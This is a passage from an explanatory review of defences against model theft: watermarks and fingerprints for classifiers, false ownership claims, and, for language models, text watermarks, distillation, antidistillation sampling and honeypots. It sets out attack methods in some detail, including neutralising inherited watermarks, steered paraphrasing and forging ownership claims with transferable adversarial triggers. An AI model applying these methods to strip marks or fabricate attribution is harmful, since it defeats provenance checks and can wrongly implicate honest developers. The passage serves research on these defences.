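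The trials reused a small number of models, probably about two dozen per dataset (four kinds of model, three training runs of each, with and without the watermark). This matters less than it might seem, because the randomness comes from the labels. If the owner draws the labels at random and keeps them secret, an unrelated model matches each one with probability exactly 1/10, however it behaves on the triggers.

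The calculation fails when the labels are not random, as in the boundary-based design, where they are correct. If independent models matched 20% of the triggers instead of 10%, a threshold of 11 would produce a false claim 42% of the time, and a threshold of 14 would do so 11% of the time. Adding triggers makes this worse. With 500 triggers, an independent model would match about 100 when the owner expected 50, which would look like overwhelming evidence of theft.

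### Marks that a copy never learns

The same experiments produced the opposite error every time the thief had only the victim's answers. Poursiami and colleagues used artificial triggers, such as geometric patterns for image models and random numbers for speech and motion data. These triggers made up about 1% of the training examples. The team focused mainly on hyperdimensional computing, which turns each input into a list of some 10,000 numbers and picks the class whose stored list is most similar, but they also tested conventional neural networks.

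The simulated attacker sent ordinary inputs to the victim and trained a new model on the hard labels. The table shows the results for the conventional networks.

| Data | Classes | Copy's agreement with victim | Victim's matches out of 50 | Copy's matches | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 10 | 98.5% | 50.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Clothing | 10 | 91.6% | 49.7 | 5.3 | 5.0 |
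| Spoken letters | 26 | 93.5% | 50.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Movement sensors | 6 | 90.8% | 50.0 | 7.7 | 8.3 |

None of the copies passed the test, for any dataset, kind of model or training run. However, the marks in the conventional networks survived almost intact when a thief with the model file trained it further on new data. This kind of mark can therefore identify a stolen file, but it did not identify copies made by model extraction. The datasets were small and the triggers looked nothing like the task's own data, so the result does not cover other kinds of mark.

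Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2020), in *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction*, explain the loss with a tiny network. It takes two numbers between 0 and 1 and answers "yes" if their sum exceeds 1. The owner adds a mark, so that the network also answers "yes" whenever the second number is −1. An attacker who sends only normal inputs ends up with a copy that answers "yes" when

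0.96x₁ + 1.08x₂ − 1 > 0,

which is close to the real rule. The copy treats a negative x₂ as zero, so on the trigger its score is at most 0.96 − 1 = −0.04, and it answers "no". The attacker has removed the mark without knowing that it existed.

### Planting the mark in the attacker's own queries

One way around this is to use the attacker's queries as triggers. *DAWN* (Szyller, Marchal and colleagues, 2019) leaves the victim model unchanged and has the service return wrong labels for a small, secret share of queries. A thief who trains a model on the service's answers also trains it on those wrong labels.

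The service decides which queries to falsify with a keyed hash, a function that turns the input and a secret key into a number that looks random. It falsifies the answer to x if

hash(key, x) < r × 2¹²⁸,

where r is the share of answers to falsify and the hash can take any value from 0 to 2¹²⁸ − 1. A second hash value determines how the service shuffles the model's highest probabilities to produce the wrong answer. The same input always gets the same answer, so repeating a query reveals nothing.

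With r at 0.5%, a Knockoff attacker who sends 100,000 pictures receives about 500 wrong labels. An attacker who needs only 1,600 queries receives about eight, and these support a strong claim only if the copy has learned most of them.

Honest clients receive wrong answers at the same rate as thieves, because the service does not try to tell the two apart. A client who sends 1,000 queries gets about five wrong answers, far fewer than with the boundary layer. But the errors can fall on any input, including one that the model classified with near certainty.

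A slightly altered input produces a different hash, so an attacker could send near-copies of each picture and discard those whose answers disagree. To prevent this, Szyller and colleagues propose hashing a coarse summary of the picture, taken from a middle layer of the victim model, so that near-copies are usually treated the same. They left this out of their watermarking experiments for simplicity.

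To test whether a copy learns the wrong labels, Szyller and colleagues assumed an attacker who had the full training set, with correct labels for everything except 250 triggers. With ordinary training, copies usually reproduced most of the 250 wrong labels, and often nearly all of them. Two common techniques that discourage memorisation weakened the watermark in a few cases. They report that, against two published extraction attacks, owners could prove theft with a probability of error below 2⁻⁶⁴, while the service lost between 0.03 and 0.5 points of accuracy.

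That probability assumes that an unrelated model matches each label by chance. This holds only if the owner fixes the triggers before the dispute. Otherwise anyone could compare two models, collect the inputs on which they disagree and present these as a watermark. The owner therefore publishes a hash of the model, and later of each client's triggers, on a time-stamped public board. A trusted judge then runs the test in confidence. Because every client sends different queries, a match also identifies the account used to steal the model.

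The thief sent all the queries himself, so he still knows that every trigger is among them. His service could check incoming inputs against his list of queries and answer any match with a second copy trained without those inputs. The design also does not help against a thief who uses the copy privately, because the judge has to be able to query it.

### Tying the mark to the task

Jia and colleagues keep the mark inside the victim model but try to make it inseparable from the task. In a typical case, the owner adds a small white square to pictures of the digit 1 and trains the model to call them 9. An ordinary network learns this with neurons it rarely uses for normal digits, so an attacker who queries only normal digits never copies the mark. Their method, called entangled watermarks, trains the network to process a marked 1 the same way as a real 9.

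The method measures how thoroughly the two groups of pictures mix. For each picture i, it computes

−log( Σ e^(−distance²/T) over pictures in the same group / Σ e^(−distance²/T) over all other pictures ).

The distances are between the network's internal representations of the pictures, and T determines how much weight close neighbours get. The result is small when a picture's neighbours belong to its own group and larger when the groups overlap. On batches that contain marked pictures, training minimises

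classification error − κ × mixing,

with the mixing averaged over pictures and added up over the network's layers. Because of the minus sign, more mixing lowers the total. A larger κ makes the mark harder to remove but costs accuracy.

Jia and colleagues tested the watermarks by having the attacker train a copy on the victim model's own training images, labelled by the victim model. The table shows how often the copy gave the watermark's chosen answer to trigger inputs, minus how often an unmarked model did.

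| Data | Ordinary mark | Entangled mark |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.3% | 65.7% |
| Clothing | 9.0% | 58.1% |
| Clothing, deeper network | 5.7% | 24.6% |
| Spoken commands | 3.6% | 41.7% |
| CIFAR10 | 7.8% | 18.7% |
| CIFAR100 | 8.3% | 21.6% |

Entangled marks survived much better than ordinary ones and lowered accuracy by an average of 0.81 points. They were also hard to remove. On the two datasets that Jia and colleagues plotted, deleting rarely used neurons brought the share of matches below 20% only after the copy had lost more than 40 points of accuracy. But the marks were weakest on the colour photographs, the most realistic images in the test. The CIFAR10 figure also had a standard deviation of 12 points between runs, so some copies probably kept very little of the mark.

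The choice of trigger also affects false claims. If the owner draws a horizontal line at the top of a 1, it looks like a 7, and a model without the watermark will classify it as a 7. Jia and colleagues warn that such triggers can lead to false claims. Their method chooses the pattern's position automatically and can alter the pictures further to make an unmarked model less likely to give the watermark's answer.

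Giving all the triggers the same label also undermines the simple calculation. If a model that was not stolen puts every strange picture into one class, it matches either all 50 triggers or none. The average over ten possible target classes is still five matches, but the owner would falsely accuse the model's developer one time in ten. This risk is greatest when the triggers come from an unrelated dataset, as they did for the deeper networks. An owner can reduce it by testing the triggers on several unmarked models before registering them.

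### How many matches to require

Raising the threshold reduces false accusations against honest developers but lets more stolen copies go undetected. The table uses the earlier example with 50 triggers, 10 classes and random labels. The last two columns assume that stolen copies match 20% and 40% of the triggers, roughly the range for entangled watermarks on colour photographs and spoken commands.

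| Matches required | False claim against an unrelated model | Copy matching 20% caught | Copy matching 40% caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.9% | 42% | 99.8% |
| 14 | 0.03% | 11% | 97% |
| 25 | one in a trillion | almost never | 10% |

The owner can avoid much of this trade-off by using more triggers. With 500 triggers and a threshold of 80 matches, the probability of a false claim is about 0.002%, and the test catches about 99% of copies that match on 20% of the triggers. This works only if unrelated models match at the rate of chance.

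The threshold also has to be higher when the owner tests more models. An owner who requires 11 matches and checks 200 unrelated models has an 85% chance of accusing at least one honest developer. Raising the threshold to 14 matches reduces that chance to about 6%.

DAWN also involves many tests, because it creates a separate mark for each client and treats a match with any of them as proof of ownership. If a service has 1,000 clients with 50 triggers each, a model that was not stolen has about a 25% chance of matching at least 14 of some client's triggers. DAWN sets much stricter limits, which deal with this problem as long as stolen copies learn the mark well.

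### Honest models that match by accident

*False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) measured how often independent models match a watermark's triggers. It examined six schemes, including DAWN and entangled watermarks, with 100 triggers each. For five of the schemes, the score is the share of triggers matched. On CIFAR10, the highest score of any independent model was 1% for DAWN and 1.8% for entangled watermarks.

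These scores are lower than the 10% expected from random guessing because the telltale answer is a wrong label for a recognisable picture, and models that are not stolen copies usually label such pictures correctly. The suspect model in these experiments was wrong on about 14% of ordinary pictures. If those errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, it would give any particular wrong answer about 1.5% of the time.

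Other schemes had higher false-match rates. A watermark designed to be nearly invisible reached 23%. A fingerprint, which looks for inputs on which the victim and its copies already behave distinctively rather than planting a mark, reached 28%. At that rate, a model that was not stolen would meet the earlier threshold of 14 matches in 50 more than half the time.

The sixth scheme, dataset inference, had the most serious problem. It checks whether a model responds differently to the owner's training data than to other data, and scores the difference on a scale up to 100. On CIFAR10, the highest score for an independent model was 90, while the lowest for a stolen copy was 73. No threshold can catch every stolen copy without also flagging that independent model. Liu and colleagues attribute the overlap to independent models trained on similar data, which is true of many commercial competitors'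 models.

### Claims that a dishonest accuser prepares in advance

Liu and colleagues are mainly concerned with an accuser who cheats. They assume he has data similar to the suspect's training data but knows nothing about the suspect's model and cannot query it. He must also register his triggers with a timestamp before the suspect's model exists, which rules out the simpler trick of studying a model and then inventing a watermark for it.

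The accuser cheats by using adversarial examples that work on many models at once. He trains several models of his own, ten in the CIFAR10 experiments, and alters ordinary pictures until all the models tend to make the mistake he wants. He then registers the altered pictures as his triggers. A model that someone else later trains on similar data will often make the same mistake on them. On one graphics processor, training the ten models takes about three hours and preparing the pictures takes about 14 minutes.

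A judge has to set the threshold before hearing any claims. Liu and colleagues considered three options: the highest score among independent models, the lowest among stolen copies, and an average over both groups, which they regard as the most sensible. The table shows the results on CIFAR10 when the accuser and the suspect used different data and network designs.

| Scheme | Best accidental match by an honest model | Average threshold | Strictest threshold | Triggers matched in the false claim |
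|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated images with wrong labels | 10% | 29% | 48% | 94.3% |
| Entangled marks | 1.8% | 32.9% | 64% | 69.3% |
| Nearly invisible marks | 23% | 61.5% | 100% | 94.3% |
| DAWN | 1% | 38.5% | 76% | 69.3% |
| Fingerprint | 28% | 57.5% | 87% | 94.3% |

The last column gives the share of triggers on which the honest suspect gave the accuser's answer, averaged over five runs, not the share of claims that succeeded. On average, the false claims passed the average threshold for all six schemes on both CIFAR10 and ImageNet. Liu and colleagues write that only the nearly invisible marks resisted false claims at the strictest threshold, but DAWN also did in the setting shown here.

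The attack also worked on a commercial product. Liu and colleagues used a public collection of celebrity photographs to prepare triggers against Amazon's Rekognition service, which detects facial features. The service gave the prepared answer for about 68% of the triggers, enough to pass the strictest threshold for every scheme. Each trigger had two possible answers, but random guessing would match 68 or more of 100 triggers only about twice in 10,000 attempts.

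A stricter threshold would not solve the problem, because it would help real thieves more than honest developers. Liu and colleagues set their thresholds using stolen copies that started from the victim's own parameters, which preserves a mark better than training a new model on the victim's answers. In Jia and colleagues' experiments, copies of the CIFAR10 model kept an entangled mark on only 18.7% of triggers. The two papers used different networks, so the comparison is rough, but a typical copy would fall below the average threshold of 32.9%, while the fabricated claim, at 69.3%, would pass.

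The 36,000 trials by Poursiami and colleagues measured accidental matches with honestly drawn triggers, so they do not contradict these results. In their design, a secret key generates both the triggers and the labels, so an accuser could not alter the triggers freely if the judge regenerated them from the key. But he could try thousands of keys and register one whose labels happen to match his own models' outputs. Finding a key with 14 matches on one model would take about 3,400 attempts on average. The claim would then succeed if the suspect's model labelled those strange patterns much as the accuser's did.

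The judge can block this by choosing the triggers, as Liu and colleagues suggest for several kinds of watermark. The owner then has to involve the judge before releasing each marked model, even if no dispute follows. This remedy is not available for DAWN because its triggers come from clients. Clients could sign their queries to prevent the owner from altering them later, but a dishonest owner could still recruit a client to send prepared pictures.

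For any scheme, the judge can also train several independent models and reject a claim that would make all of them look stolen. An accuser could learn to evade this check by filing repeated claims, so the judge would have to limit the number of claims or charge for them.

Adversarial training gives honest developers some protection. On CIFAR10, it reduced the share of prepared triggers that a suspect model matched from 94.3% to 32.5%, but that share is still above the average threshold of 29% for the scheme that uses unrelated images. The model's accuracy also fell from 86.3% to 83.1%, and Liu and colleagues put the extra training time at three to thirty times the usual amount.

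## Language models

The defences described so far protect models that sort inputs into classes. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the service draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. An answer of 400 tokens takes 400 such draws, so the same question can produce different answers. No single boundary separates the answers, so a defender has no boundary zone to watch.

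An unusual query is weak evidence of copying, because an honest client may ask for a poem, a tax calculation and a summary of a court case in one afternoon. An attacker can also ask exactly what honest clients ask. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a mathematical proof, which a researcher may want for their work and an attacker may want as training data.

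### Training on the victim's answers

Attackers usually copy a language model by distillation. They collect the victim's answers to many questions and train a surrogate to predict those answers token by token. Papers on distillation call the victim the "teacher" and the surrogate the "student". The most valuable answers include a reasoning trace, the step-by-step working that a model writes before its final answer. *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) quotes terms of use in which OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta forbid distillation.

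In 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek was accused of training on the outputs of American developers' models. Javaheri and colleagues write that the accusations were later rebutted, and cite publications by Anthropic and Google to show that they returned in 2026. Their summary gives no false-alarm rate for whatever detection method led to the accusations. Without one, outsiders cannot tell how many heavy but honest users a developer would mistake for copiers.

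### A watermark in the choice of words

A provider can mark its model's text so that it can later recognise the text and models trained on it. Kirchenbauer and others published an influential method, the green list, in 2023. Before each token, the provider feeds the preceding few tokens and a secret key into a hash function, and uses the result to split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. It adds a constant δ to the model's score for every green token, which multiplies that token's odds against any red token by e^δ.

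Suppose the model has written "The soup was" and gives "hot" a probability of 50%, "warm" 30% and "cold" 20%. If only "warm" is green and δ is 2, the probability of "warm" rises to 76%. After a different word, the lists change and "warm" may be red.

Anyone with the key can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens in a text. If a share γ of the vocabulary is green, unmarked text of T tokens should contain about γT green ones. The test measures the excess in standard deviations:

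z = (green tokens − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T).

With γ at one half, an unmarked text of 200 tokens should contain about 100 green ones. If a text contains 130, z is 4.2. If each token were an independent coin toss, unmarked text would score at least that high about once in 75,000 times. This probability is the text's p-value, and a small p-value is evidence of a watermark.

The green list changes the model's probabilities and can make the text worse. Other schemes change only the source of the randomness. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) builds on one in which the key gives each candidate token v a number Rᵥ between 0 and 1. The service picks the token with the largest Rᵥ^(1/pᵥ), where pᵥ is the token's probability. Averaged over keys, it picks each token with probability exactly pᵥ. The chosen tokens tend to have high values of R, so the detector adds up −ln(1 − R) over the text.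 Unmarked text averages 1 per token, and marked text averages more.

With a single key, the same question always gets the same answer. Sander and colleagues restore some variety by switching at random between two keys. In 6,000 comparisons, human judges saw no difference in quality between marked and unmarked answers. But on one set of programming tasks, accuracy fell by almost four points because some marked programs lacked an import line. The researchers attribute the differences across their benchmarks to chance.

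Google uses a related scheme, SynthID-Text, in its Gemini chatbot. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) announced in August that future Claude models would use a version of it to comply with the European Union's AI Act. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, models launched in the EU since 2 August 2026 support marking from the start. The August announcement says that the mark is weak in short passages, factual text and code, where the model has few free choices. It gives no false-positive rate and does not mention distillation. The mark carries no information about the client, so unlike DAWN's wrong labels, it could not identify the account an attacker used.

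### When the stated error rate is wrong

The calculation for 200 tokens assumed that each token in unmarked text is green or red independently of the others. Repetition breaks this assumption, because the same preceding words always produce the same lists. Suppose a person writes a ten-token line 20 times. If seven of the ten tokens happen to be green, the test counts about 140 green tokens out of 200 and gives a p-value below one in 100 million, even though a ten-token line has seven or more green tokens by chance 17% of the time.

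The remedy is to count each combination of preceding words and next token only once. Sander and colleagues do this, crediting a 2023 paper by Fernandez and others. They checked their test's false-positive rate on a million unmarked Wikipedia passages of 256 tokens each. The measured rate closely matched the stated rate down to about one in 10,000. A million passages are too few to confirm much smaller rates, and Wikipedia articles contain less repetition than contracts, forms or computer logs do.

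Sander and colleagues used another model to answer questions in five languages. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the test detected only 63.3% of the marked answers.

The control results of Pan and colleagues show how a test's error can grow with sample length. P-values for unmarked text should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a median near 0.5. For a version of SynthID-Text that ignores the preceding words, the median for unmarked text was 0.967 on samples of 1,000 tokens, 0.995 on 2,000 and 0.999 on 3,000. This error was harmless because only a low p-value leads to an accusation. It probably arose because the key happened to give low values to some common words. A key with the opposite values would have produced medians of 0.033, 0.005 and 0.001. An owner who accepted a 1% false-alarm rate would then have flagged most of the unmarked samples of 2,000 tokens.

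Another problem is that the z-score relies on a normal distribution, which is only an approximation for short texts. Wang and Luan report that recent studies replace the z-score test with tests designed for small samples.

### How the mark reaches a copy

A surrogate trained on marked text learns the preference for green tokens. If "warm" follows "was" unusually often in the training text, it will in the surrogate's output too. The owner can then run the watermark test on that output.

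Tom Sander and others described this inheritance in 2024 and called it "radioactivity". *DITTO* (2025) cites their finding that training text can leave a detectable trace even when only a small fraction of it is marked. Pan and colleagues write that the early results had p-values below 10⁻³⁰, even when the owner's test prompts were unrelated to the training text.

How well a surrogate model inherits the watermark depends strongly on how many preceding tokens determine the lists. Pan and colleagues used GLM-4-9b-chat to generate 200,000 watermarked question-and-answer pairs and trained Llama-7b on them. The table shows the median p-value for one-million-token samples from this surrogate.

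| Preceding tokens used | Green list | SynthID-Text |
|---|---|---|
| None (the lists never change) | below 10⁻²⁵⁰⁰⁰ | below 10⁻⁴⁰⁰⁰ |
| 1 | below 10⁻²⁵⁰⁰ | below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰ |
| 2 | 2 × 10⁻²³ | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.64 |

The surrogate has to see a combination of preceding tokens many times to learn which words tend to follow it. With three preceding tokens, most combinations are too rare. The owner could use shorter combinations, but these repeat more within a text and so make false positives more likely.

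Sander and colleagues nevertheless detected inheritance with three preceding tokens and far less training text. Their victim, a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, wrote solutions to 5,000 maths problems. They filtered these solutions and trained a three-billion-parameter surrogate, Qwen2.5-3B, on the remaining 1,991 to 2,408, depending on the watermark. The surrogate's accuracy on school maths problems rose from 64.5% to between 75% and 80%. All three watermarks they tried left a detectable trace, with a p-value of about 10⁻¹¹⁰ for their own.

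Their test is more sensitive but needs more access. The owner feeds the original training solutions back into the surrogate and records its most probable token at each position. The owner therefore has to know which answers the attacker used and has to see the surrogate's predictions for a text that the owner supplies. A rival that offers only a chat window may not allow this.

A surrogate can also pick up a mark without seeing the victim's text. Some developers train a model on scores that another model gives to its answers. *Radioactive Feedback* (2026) reports that a provider can hide a mark in those scores, and that the mark then affects the form of the trained model's answers and how it solves problems. The mark was still detectable after further training, but deliberate attempts to remove it weakened it more.

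### Removing an inherited mark

Pan and colleagues tested three ways to remove the watermark. In the first, the attacker has another model paraphrase all the training text. In the second, the attacker also steers the paraphrasing away from words the watermark seems to favour. The third, neutralisation, leaves the training text unchanged and corrects the surrogate after training.

To neutralise the watermark, the attacker compares the surrogate's predictions before and after training. For each common sequence of preceding tokens, the attacker averages the predictions over every place the sequence occurs and notes which next tokens have become more likely. Changes that come from learning the subject matter vary from place to place and largely cancel out in the average, but the watermark's bias remains because it depends only on the preceding tokens. The attacker then lowers the scores of the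 favoured tokens whenever the surrogate generates text.

The table shows median p-values for text written by the Llama-7b surrogate.

| Watermark | Preceding tokens used | Tokens tested | No removal | Paraphrased | Steered paraphrase | Neutralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 1 | 30,000 | 8 × 10⁻⁷⁹ | 10⁻⁷ | 0.74 | 0.012 |
| Green list | 2 | 1,000,000 | 2 × 10⁻²³ | 0.86 | 0.37 | 0.86 |
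| SynthID-Text | 1 | 30,000 | 2 × 10⁻²⁸ | 0.015 | 0.45 | 0.044 |

Steered paraphrasing removed the mark most reliably, but it lowered the surrogate's score on a conversation benchmark by 26% to 51%. Neutralisation never lowered the score by more than 5%. Pan and colleagues conclude that both methods eliminate the mark thoroughly.

For neutralisation, this conclusion holds only for the amounts of text tested. In the first row of the table, the neutralised surrogate's p-value was 0.099 on 10,000 tokens, 0.034 on 20,000 and 0.012 on 30,000. It fell as fast as it would if a weak but steady mark remained. If the trend continues, 100,000 tokens would give a p-value of roughly one in 40,000. The owner would then need about 70 times as much text as without neutralisation to reach the same confidence, which is feasible if the suspect model is open to the public.

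Attackers may unintentionally weaken the mark by training on text from several victim models. When Pan and colleagues trained a surrogate on equal amounts of text from two victims with opposite green lists, the p-value for detecting the mark rose from 4 × 10⁻²⁸ to 0.28. Opposite lists are an extreme case, but the mark also weakened as the researchers added more victims with random keys, while the surrogate performed as well as before.

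The mark can also cause text to be attributed to the wrong model. *DITTO* describes an attack that trains a surrogate on marked text, extracts the preference the surrogate inherited, and adds it to the output of an unrelated model, so that the resulting text appears to come from the victim. *Unified attacks to large language model watermarks* (2025) uses a surrogate both to remove marks and to strengthen them, and warns that harmful text could be falsely attributed to the victim's developer.

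An honest developer's model could pick up a watermark even if the developer never queried the victim model. People publish text written by Claude and Gemini on the web, where other developers collect training data. A positive test shows at most that a model learned from watermarked text, not who queried the service or whether anyone broke its terms of use.

### Reasoning traces that spoil a copy

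Some providers may prefer to make their answers useless for training. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea behind prediction poisoning to text. The service changes how it samples tokens so that a surrogate trained on the reasoning trace gets worse at a chosen task.

The owner uses a small model as a stand-in for the surrogate and computes g, the direction in which a change in its parameters would most quickly increase its errors on the task. The owner then stores a second copy of the stand-in, moved a tiny distance ε in that direction. For each candidate token, the service computes

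Δ = (log-probability in the worsened copy − log-probability in the original) / ε.

When a token has a high Δ, the worsened copy assigns it a higher probability, so training a surrogate on that token pushes the surrogate towards the worsened copy. The service adds λΔ to the token's score, and a larger λ damages both the surrogate and the answer more. This takes two extra runs of the small model per token, regardless of vocabulary size.

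Savani and colleagues used antidistillation sampling to protect a seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek model (the victim) and trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model (the surrogate) on its traces. They compared this method with making the victim's choices more random. Added randomness pushed the surrogate's accuracy below its level before training only when it also reduced the victim's accuracy to 20%. Antidistillation sampling had the same effect on the surrogate while the victim stayed 70% accurate, but an honest client would still get wrong answers to three questions in ten.

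Accuracy also does not measure all of the harm to clients. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) found that the method can make a reasoning trace switch to another language in the middle of an answer to an English question. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) shows traces with random tokens inserted, including one that starts normally and then repeats a single character. A client who reads the reasoning to check the answer could no longer do so, even when the answer is right. An attacker could also spot such traces and discard them.

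Later defences try to do less visible damage. *Hiding in Plain Sight* alters only the sentences in which the model reconsiders its approach, and finds that altering random sentences instead harms the surrogate much less. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) rewrites the traces while trying to keep everything a reader would need. It reports weaker surrogates at sizes up to 32 billion parameters.

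Most of these tests measured the surrogate right after distillation. Javaheri and colleagues argue that a serious attacker would continue with reinforcement learning, in which the surrogate attempts problems with checkable answers and training makes its successful attempts more likely. Distillation widens the range of problems that the surrogate can solve in at least one of many attempts, which gives reinforcement learning more successes to reinforce.

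Javaheri and colleagues tested antidistillation sampling at three strengths, which reduced the victim's own performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. After distillation, the surrogates trained on altered traces did worse than one trained on normal traces. After reinforcement learning, this gap almost disappeared at the two lower strengths. It persisted at the highest strength, but the victim then performed so badly that a surrogate could learn little from its traces. Javaheri and colleagues doubt that a provider would accept even the 10% loss. Their victim had only 1.5 billion parameters and their surrogate half a billion, so the result may not carry over fully to commercial models.

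As a defence against extraction, GPT, Claude and Gemini models currently show clients a summary of the reasoning instead of the full trace. Javaheri and colleagues gave such summaries and the final answers to a weak model, which wrote out plausible full traces. After distillation and reinforcement learning, a surrogate trained on these reconstructions improved about as much as one trained on the original traces. They conclude that any defence probably fails if it reveals enough to reconstruct the reasoning approximately. This is a problem for methods that rewrite traces without losing information, because the information they keep for honest readers may be enough for an attacker to train a surrogate.

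### A honeypot of useless knowledge

Dai and Dong (2026), in *Let Them Steal*, propose a defence that leaves the model's answers intact but appends a sentence of bait when a client looks suspicious. The sentence mentions one of 1,500 topics, prepared by the model's owner, that sound relevant but are useless for training a surrogate model, such as obsolete medical theories. Each topic's entry mentions three others, so an attacker who takes new questions from terms in earlier answers moves from one bait topic to the next and wastes queries.

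One experiment used a honeypot to protect GPT-4.1 and trained a surrogate, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, on 500 answers. Across five medical, financial and legal benchmarks, the honeypot reduced the surrogate's average agreement with GPT-4.1 from 44.0% to 37.8%. Results on one medical benchmark show that the effect depended on how the attacker chose questions.

| Source of the attacker's questions | Agreement lost (points) | Queries spent on useless topics |
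|---|---|---|
| Terms in earlier answers | 7.8 | 76% |
| A fixed pool, most uncertain first | 4.4 | 30% |
| A list fixed in advance | 2.7 | 20% |
| Imitations of the benchmark's questions | 0.9 | 8% |

The last figure has a standard deviation of 1.1 points, so there may be no effect. An attacker who split the 500 queries over 20 sessions also lost only about a point. An attack with 200,000 queries, the number of answers in Pan and colleagues' experiments, would quickly exhaust 1,500 topics.

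Dai and Dong report no false alarms among 8,242 benchmark questions and 500 simulated honest sessions of 50 questions each, but their formula could not have produced any in these tests. The suspicion score starts at 0.20 and gains 0.15 if the question has at least eight tokens, 0.15 if it contains a word such as "explain", and up to 0.35 as the session gets longer. The alarm threshold is 0.60. A single question cannot score much above 0.50, and a session of 50 questions cannot exceed 0.57, whatever the client asks.

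Longer sessions could cause false alarms. With the settings given for 500 queries, a long question containing "explain" passes the threshold from about the 72nd query onward. A student revising for an exam could easily ask that many questions. Dai and Dong simulated such a student, with 100 questions in a session, and report no alarms. Under the formula, this is possible only if none of the last 29 or so questions was both long and contained "explain".

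The reported detection of attackers does not fit the formula either. Dai and Dong state that the alarm came at the fifth query, when the score could not have exceeded 0.51. They also report an average score of 0.86 for attackers, although the formula's four parts add up to at most 0.85. The experiments may have used a different formula, in which case the printed one is of little use for predicting honest clients' scores.

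A false alarm harms an honest client less here than a blocked account or a wrong label would, but it still does some harm. One published template adds the claim that the mechanism in the answer "shares similarities with" the bait topic. The service picks the unvisited topic with the most links, but every topic has three, so the choice has nothing to do with the question. A medical student could therefore read that a modern treatment resembles an unrelated, obsolete theory.
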